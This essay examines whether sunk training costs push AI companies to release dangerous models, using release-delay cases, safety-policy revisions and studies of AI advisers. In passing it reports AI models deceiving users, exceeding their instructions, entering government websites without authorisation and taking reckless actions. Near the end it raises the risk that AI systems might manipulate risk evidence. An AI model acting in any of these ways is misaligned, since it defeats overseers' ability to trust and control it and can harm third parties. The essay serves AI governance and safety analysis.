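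OpenAI cancelled the launch after its own researchers raised concerns, even though several ideas from earlier sections implied that it would release the model. The launch was only days or weeks away, so people might have felt that the project was nearly complete. The fault also reflected badly on the people who had trained the model, which gave them an earlier judgement to defend. The case shows that a company can hold back a finished model shortly before launch because of how it behaves, even when nobody outside has forced it to.

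Other things made the decision easier. OpenAI could keep selling the predecessor, and customers don't want a product that misleads them about its work, so V may have been small or even negative. The name also suggests an update to an existing model. If OpenAI had mostly retrained GPT-6, it could have spent far less than a new model would cost. The political setting would also have made it hard to defend releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

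Press reports also differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont called it a delay. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models instead. The difference matters because people who dislike closing an account at a loss should find a delay much easier to accept than a cancellation.

### Expensive models that disappointed

Companies have also given up on models for commercial reasons. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with almost two trillion parameters, while still training it. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training it but held it back because of poor results in internal tests, and that senior staff had discussed abandoning it.

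Meta did not publish the cost, but the figures in its announcement allow a rough estimate. Behemoth used 288 billion of its parameters at a time, and Meta described a training set of about 30 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter in use per token:

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ calculations

Meta said that each chip performed 390 trillion calculations a second, so Behemoth's training run would have taken about 37 million chip-hours. At two dollars per chip-hour, the run would have cost roughly $74 million, excluding post-training, failed runs and research. That was a small loss for a company worth well over a trillion dollars. If people respond to sunk costs as a share of the firm's value, as Guenzel's measure assumes, the money spent on Behemoth should have put almost no pressure on Meta to release it.

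OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. In April, OpenAI told developers that they would lose access in July because the newer GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. ChatGPT users kept access for longer. GPT-4.5's final training run cost less than Epoch AI's total of about $500 million, which covers several such runs.

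These cases show that companies don't always use a model after spending heavily on it, but they are weak evidence of how a company would treat a dangerous one. A company gains little by offering a model that performs badly or costs too much to run, and even a biased executive can see that, whereas a dangerous model may be very profitable. The GPT-4.5 case also partly fits a sunk cost effect. OpenAI said from the start that it wasn't sure it would keep offering such an expensive model to developers, and the money already spent may have been one reason it offered the model at all. It could equally have wanted to learn what customers would do with it.

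### Cheaper models and longer waits

Staged release is older than the expensive models. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, saying that people could use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already reproduced the full model with about $50,000 of cloud computing, which gives an idea of the model's cost. Fortune (2026) noted that Amodei was working at OpenAI at the time.

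GPT-2 was a cheap model, and OpenAI's nine-month wait to release it was long by the company's later standards. The sunk cost hypothesis predicts longer waits for cheaper models, but OpenAI also had little to lose by waiting. It was not selling GPT-2 and had no large group of customers who might leave for a rival.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In 2023, the company wrote that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public, and that it began releasing Claude once the gap with other available models had narrowed. It made Claude generally available in March 2023, after testing it with selected companies for a few months and more than three months after ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic has not published the model's cost, but the company had raised only about $700 million in total by the end of 2022.

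OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, saying that it was still completing safety checks, and opened it to paying subscribers two months later. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final training run cost about $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. The cheaper model had the shorter wait, but that wait is counted from Google's announcement because the public doesn't know when training ended.

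The waits seem to have become shorter as models became more expensive, from nine months for GPT-2 to nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Competition also increased over this period, and any attempt to explain the shorter waits by the amount spent would have to account for it. In 2019 no company sold a chatbot based on a large language model. By 2026 several companies were releasing leading models every few months, and a delay could use up much of the revenue window.

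### Less time for tests

A company can also respond to pressure by releasing a model on schedule after fewer tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week that May. People familiar with the process said the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

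In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models. Testers had six months to assess GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Spending on leading models rose over this period while testing time fell. But the people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, and the launch party story fits pressure from a fixed date, like the commitment to deadlines seen in IT projects. Neither report described executives arguing that they had spent too much to wait. This is only weak evidence against a sunk cost effect, because people may not make that argument to colleagues and may not notice that past spending is influencing them.

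The length of a test is also a poor measure of safety. An automated test might cover more in a day than manual testing does in a month, while some faults appear only after long use. Anthropic spent several weeks evaluating Mythos Preview, and its report on the model acknowledged that late in that process it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

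### What a company gains from a model it withholds

These cases are hard to interpret because a company can benefit from a model without releasing it to the public. Suppose general release would be worth $4 billion to a company, but it can earn $3 billion by using the model internally and selling access to a few large customers. The company gives up only $1 billion by withholding the model from everyone else, so outsiders who think it gave up $4 billion will overestimate its restraint.

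Arkes and Blumer thought that sunk costs affect people mainly because people dislike waste. If they were right, a company with an expensive model would feel pressure to use it somewhere, but only weak pressure to sell it to the public.

Anthropic's employees began using Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review, whereas the public waited months for a model of its class. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* that the company could earn billions of dollars more in revenue if it stopped its employees from using its models and sold that computing capacity instead. If Anthropic is choosing sensibly, it must expect internal use to be worth at least that much.

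When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's ability to help build other AI systems. At first it made the model's answers to requests for this kind of help worse without telling users. After complaints, it began to refuse the requests openly or pass them to a weaker model, as *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* recounts. This let Anthropic sell the model to the public while denying its rivals some of the abilities most useful for catching up.

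Meta had already used Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models that it did release, so part of the spending on Behemoth had paid off before Meta decided whether to release it.

Anthropic reported that early versions of Mythos Preview in rare cases took reckless actions while employees were using them. Researchers testing the sunk-cost hypothesis should therefore also examine how quickly companies allow internal use of expensive models, what they let the models do, and whether they stop that use when something goes wrong. Companies publish much less about these decisions than about releases.

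### What these cases can test

The table sets out the cases together. The costs cover only the final training run and are mostly rough estimates.

| Model | Estimated cost | Reason given or reported | Who went without | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $50,000 | Fake news and spam | Public (full version) | 9 months | No strong evidence of misuse |
| Claude, 2022 | Undisclosed | Priority for safety research | Public | About a year | Smaller gap to rival models |
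| GPT-4 | $40 million | Safety tests and training | Public | 7 months | Planned release |
| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | Safety checks | Public | At least 2 months | Planned release |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | $74 million | Poor performance | Everyone outside Meta | Indefinitely | No general release |
| GPT-4.5 | Under $500 million | High running cost | Developers, after July 2025 | Permanently | Cheaper model replaced it |
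| Mythos Preview | Undisclosed | Help with cyberattacks | All but about 200 organisations | 9 weeks | Fable 5, with safeguards |
| Fable 5 | Undisclosed | Government order | All customers | 19 days | Government lifted controls |
| GPT-5.6 | Undisclosed | Government request | All but about 20 companies at first | 13 days | Planned general release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Undisclosed | Deception and unauthorised actions | Public | Launch cancelled | OpenAI turned to later models |

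The most important cost figures are missing. There is no public figure for any of the four models from 2026, and the estimates for the others exclude the research behind them. Even complete figures would not isolate the effect of sunk costs on release decisions, because capability, expected revenue, danger and competition all rose along with cost. In the table, a model with a nine-month wait differs from one with a 13-day wait in all these respects.

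Even if everything else were equal, ten cases would be too few. Suppose companies release half of the dangerous models that were cheap to build and 70% of those that were expensive, a large difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 93 models of each kind. Companies have built far fewer leading models than that, and most of them were not known to be dangerous.

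Outsiders also see only some of the decisions. A company may shelve a model it never announced, or release one after playing down an unpublished test result. These missing cases can completely hide an effect of past spending. Suppose companies finish 10 cheap and 10 expensive models that are equally dangerous, and release 5 of the cheap ones and 8 of the expensive ones. The public learns about every release and about both withheld expensive models, because those make headlines, but about only one of the 5 withheld cheap models. In the public record, companies would then have released 8 of 10 expensive models (80%) and 5 of 6 cheap ones (83%), so past spending would appear to make no difference.

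## Deciding before the money is spent

Some safeguards against the influence of past spending cost little, so a company can adopt them before it has proof of a problem. Each safeguard works only against particular pressures. Having someone new make the release decision should weaken the wish to defend an earlier choice, but the expected revenue is just as tempting. Setting money aside in case a model fails its tests eases the financial pressure, but an executive who championed the model may still want it released.

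### What has reduced escalation

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) tested several safeguards on people dividing a marketing budget between a brewery's light and non-alcoholic beers. The participants had already backed one of the beers, and it was selling badly. They gave it less money if the researchers made failure less threatening, or judged them on how they decided instead of on the result. Setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the beer missed them also helped.

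Before training begins, an AI company could tell its executives that withholding a dangerous model will not count against them, and tie their bonuses to the quality of testing instead of the launch date. That should reduce both their need to justify the spending and their worry about their careers. The company would have to base its limit for release on the danger itself, such as how much the model helps with a cyberattack, rather than on sales targets, because a dangerous model may sell very well.

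In the product-launch experiments by Boulding and colleagues, only a stopping rule fixed in advance or a new decision-maker made executives less committed to a failing product.

Evidence from real projects is less clear-cut. *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* (Keil and Robey, 1999) draws on interviews with 42 auditors about software projects that companies had rescued or sensibly abandoned. No approach worked every time. Senior managers, internal auditors or outside consultants usually started the change, and companies then managed their existing resources better or changed how much they committed. Because the evidence comes from auditors' memories, it may exaggerate the part auditors played. It also covers only projects that did change course, so it doesn't show how often the same steps failed elsewhere.

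### Why timing matters

Before a training run, a company can still avoid paying for it, so the cost is a reason not to start. Once the company has paid, the cost is no longer relevant to whether it should release the model, but the expected revenue still is.

Suppose a run would cost $2 billion, the model would bring in $3 billion, and its release would do $1.5 billion of expected harm. Before training, the project is worth 3 − 1.5 − 2 = −$0.5 billion, so the company should not start. If it trains the model anyway, release is worth 3 − 1.5 = +$1.5 billion, so it should go ahead. Releasing the model is not a sunk cost mistake, just as it was not a mistake to finish the railway that was not worth starting. The more a run costs, the more models will be worth releasing once they exist even though nobody should have trained them, and for those models the decision that matters is whether to train.

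In practice, the company doesn't know in advance whether a model will be dangerous. Suppose it commits itself to withholding any model that fails its tests, and that a withheld model earns nothing. If a safe model brings in $3 billion and each run costs $2 billion, the plan works only if failures are fairly rare:

| Chance that a model fails its tests | Average profit per run | Revenue needed from each released model to break even |
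|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 20% | $0.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 33% | $0 | $3.0 billion |
| 50% | −$0.5 billion | $4.0 billion |

A company that expects one model in five to fail could plan ten runs, spend $20 billion and count on revenue of $24 billion from the eight it releases. If it instead counted on selling all ten and promised lenders $26 billion, it would be $2 billion short after two failures, and its owners might gain by gambling on the release of a failed model, which is known as risk shifting. A budget that allows for failures removes that pressure. To draw one up, executives also have to say how often they expect to withhold a model, and they do so before anyone is attached to a particular one.

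In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training, or to wait a long time between training and release. The version that took effect in July 2026 has no such provision.

### Testing a model while it is still training

Engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can test each one for dangerous abilities. Stopping is easier if the tests reveal a serious problem early. A company that stops a quarter of the way through a $2 billion run saves $1.5 billion. At 90%, it would save only $0.2 billion and would also have to resist the completion effect, the urge to finish a project that is nearly done.

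The 2023 policy combined such tests with a margin of safety. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing, which counts better training methods as well as more chips. Its warning thresholds had to leave enough room that a model that passed would need at least a sixfold increase to become dangerous. The next tests, due after a fourfold increase, should therefore take place before the model reached that point.

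The schedule proved hard to follow. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter schedule had led staff to put frequent tests ahead of better ones. It also dropped the fixed buffer, saying that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence.

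Those reasons are sensible, but acting on them leaves more to people's judgement at the end of a run, when the company has spent the most. Early tests also miss some dangers, because a model may learn to use tools or deceive its testers only in post-training, after the company has paid for most of the computing.

### A promise made in 2023 and dropped in 2026

The best-known feature of Anthropic's original scaling policy was a rule set before the money was spent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would have to pause.

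The rule led Anthropic to do costly work on stronger protections against the misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons, and these were in place when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the accompanying security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the main threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but the company changed the rule when an expensive model was nearly ready, which is the situation an advance rule is meant to guard against.

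In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the commitment. Anthropic now separates the safety measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

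The argument that rivals are about to release something just as dangerous is about the future, so it does not depend on sunk costs. A release does add less risk in that case, but every company can say this about the others. If they all do, each can justify going ahead while the total danger keeps rising.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had pushed for the change for about a year because he thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. He also wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and accepted some of the blame on its behalf for letting people think it could not. There is a good case that strict rules can distort judgement, because if crossing a threshold would stop the whole company, its staff have a strong reason to conclude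 that a model falls just short.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Time magazine that without clear thresholds, risk could build up gradually, with no single moment that would set off alarms. Clear thresholds also let outsiders see when a company has broken its word, which is much harder with a general promise to weigh risks against benefits.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. This awkward timing doesn't show that money spent on the model caused the change, which Karnofsky had long sought. Competition and expected revenue could explain it just as well. Whatever the cause, a company that can rewrite its own rule loses only some trust by doing so. That loss may have been enough to deter Anthropic in 2023, when it had little revenue, but not in 2026.

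### What the policy still promises

Version 3.4 still includes a few promises to delay, all of which depend on competitors. The strongest apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress (roughly a doubling of its pace).

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
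| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
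| Competitors are close and some have weak safety measures | No delay, though it would strongly consider one |

The situation in the last row is probably the most likely. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a long lead would be hard to find. The promises also don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it is good at cyberattacks.

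The policy gives some power to people with less at stake. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve Anthropic's regular risk reports and any resulting plans for training or release. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the trust that chooses most of its members must approve it too. Outside reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, publish comments on some reports, but they can't block a release. A chief executive who approved a costly run therefore still has a large say in whether the model is safe enough.

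Anthropic may already be subject to some of the newer rules. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says the company had activated part of the policy before its share sale in November.

### A delay before training

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay that the policy did not require. Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The passage in Amodei's essay is about the start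 of pre-training, though some news reports, such as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), described the delay as a pause in releases.

A delay at this stage avoids several of the pressures described earlier, because the company has not yet paid for the run, nobody has a finished model to defend, and the chips can do other work. The company still loses revenue, however. In the earlier example of a model whose $4 billion profit shrinks by a quarter each month, a six-week delay costs about $1.4 billion whether it comes before training or after.

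Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have been reacting to other news, such as rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in code-breaking. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

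Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing when that hurt the company, and sometimes hasn't.

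Amodei also announced that, on a trial basis, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally to help improve the abilities of later models. He wants a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models across the industry. The trial rule is one of the few proposals that cover what a company does with a model it has withheld from the public. More rules may follow, since Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

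### Limits that rivals agree on

A company that stops alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, but if they all stop at the same point, each risks less by waiting. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when they can show adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

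Such limits need a common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a probability of one in two would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a level that models may not go below. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for such a measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing its own figures, which was somewhat against its own interests.

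Companies can usually predict a model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so they could tell before paying for a large run whether the model was likely to cross a perplexity limit. This gives perplexity an advantage for early decisions over most tests for dangerous abilities, which need a model that is already fairly capable.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. A company could then stay within the limit during pre-training and create the dangerous abilities afterwards.

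A disputable measure could also bring back the pressure that setting a limit early is meant to avoid. If a $5 billion run ended just past the limit, the company would have a strong incentive to argue that the test used the wrong text.

### Deciders who did not pay

Drug regulators decide whether to approve products that someone else has paid to develop. Sacks and colleagues (2014), in the medical journal JAMA, examined 302 applications for new drugs that companies sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half on the first attempt and about three-quarters eventually. Companies had already paid for trials of the drugs it turned down. The FDA loses none of that money when it rejects a drug, and its officials have no earlier decision to defend because they didn't choose which drug to develop.

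Officials face other pressures, however. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis. Officials can also be too cautious, because the public notices a harmful drug more readily than the harm done by keeping a useful one off the market.

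The FDA also gets involved before most of the money is spent. A company needs its clearance to begin testing a drug on people, and often discusses the design of the largest and most expensive trials with the agency in advance. Investors fund one stage at a time and expect most drugs to fail, so they rely on the successes to cover the losses. The AI equivalent would be a regulator that could set conditions before a large training run, and budgets that allow for some models being refused release. The conditions would also have to cover use inside the company, which is a much smaller concern with a rejected drug.

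At present, outsiders at AI companies mostly observe. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have employee-like access. These evaluators can warn people about a model, which makes bad news harder to hide, but the company still decides whether to release it.

### AI systems as advisers

An AI system has no career to protect and has spent no money of its own, so it might seem a good adviser on whether to release an expensive model. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested this by giving o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, versions of Staw's two-division problem in 6,500 trials. The table shows what o4-mini did when the chosen division had performed badly.

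| Role given to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Made both decisions alone | Gave the failing division $4.65 million of $20 million |
| Took over from someone who had made the first decision | Gave it $5.18 million of $20 million |
| Advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in it | Agreed in 0 of 500 trials |
| Made the decision after talking to a second copy acting as its assistant | Escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46%) |
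| Decided jointly with a second copy as an equal | Escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99%) |
| Played an executive whose career and finances were tied to it | Gave it 69% of $50 million on average |

The model did better than people when it worked alone. It gave the chosen division over $14 million after good results and about $5 million after bad ones, even when it had made the first choice itself. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who had made the first choice and then seen bad results gave $8.41 million. The results with two copies of the model suggest that a company should not assume several AI advisers will correct each other.

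Those results need care because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The average share of money for one division is 46% in one group and 99% in the other, but only 49% for both groups together, which is impossible with groups of nearly equal size. The adviser's answers are also odd. According to the paper, the adviser backed only 13% of proposals to move money out of a failing division, but 86% of proposals to move money out of a successful one.

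The model played an executive who had championed the division for two decades, held share options tied to it, and faced a divorce and a child's college fees. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison group without these details, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The options alone might give an executive a selfish reason to invest.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) looked for a weaker influence by testing Jev, a model that chooses between fixed answers and gives a probability for each. They asked it about Arkes and Blumer's radar-evading plane, and about a rewritten version of the same problem, 2,000 times in all. Jev never chose to invest, but past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to 6 or 7% in the original problem, and from zero to about 9% in the rewritten one.

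An increase of that size could matter if software acted on the probability instead of the answer. For example, a company might send a model back for review whenever its adviser put the chance that release was wrong above 92%. Money already spent could then lower the figure from 99% to 91% and prevent the review. The increase in the original problem may be partly reasonable, though, because finishing a nearly complete plane is better value than starting one.

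Good answers to famous problems may also be weak evidence of good answers to new ones. Jev solved a well-known probability puzzle all 500 times but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times. Imperatrice and colleagues note that other studies of language models disagree about sunk costs, with one finding little effect and another finding effects that vary between models.

Companies can test an AI adviser for sunk cost bias in a way they can't test a board. They could give it the same safety results thousands of times, change only the amount spent on training, and see whether its advice changes. This wouldn't reveal every reason to distrust the adviser, which could also have an interest in whether a model like itself is released. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, they might manipulate the evidence.
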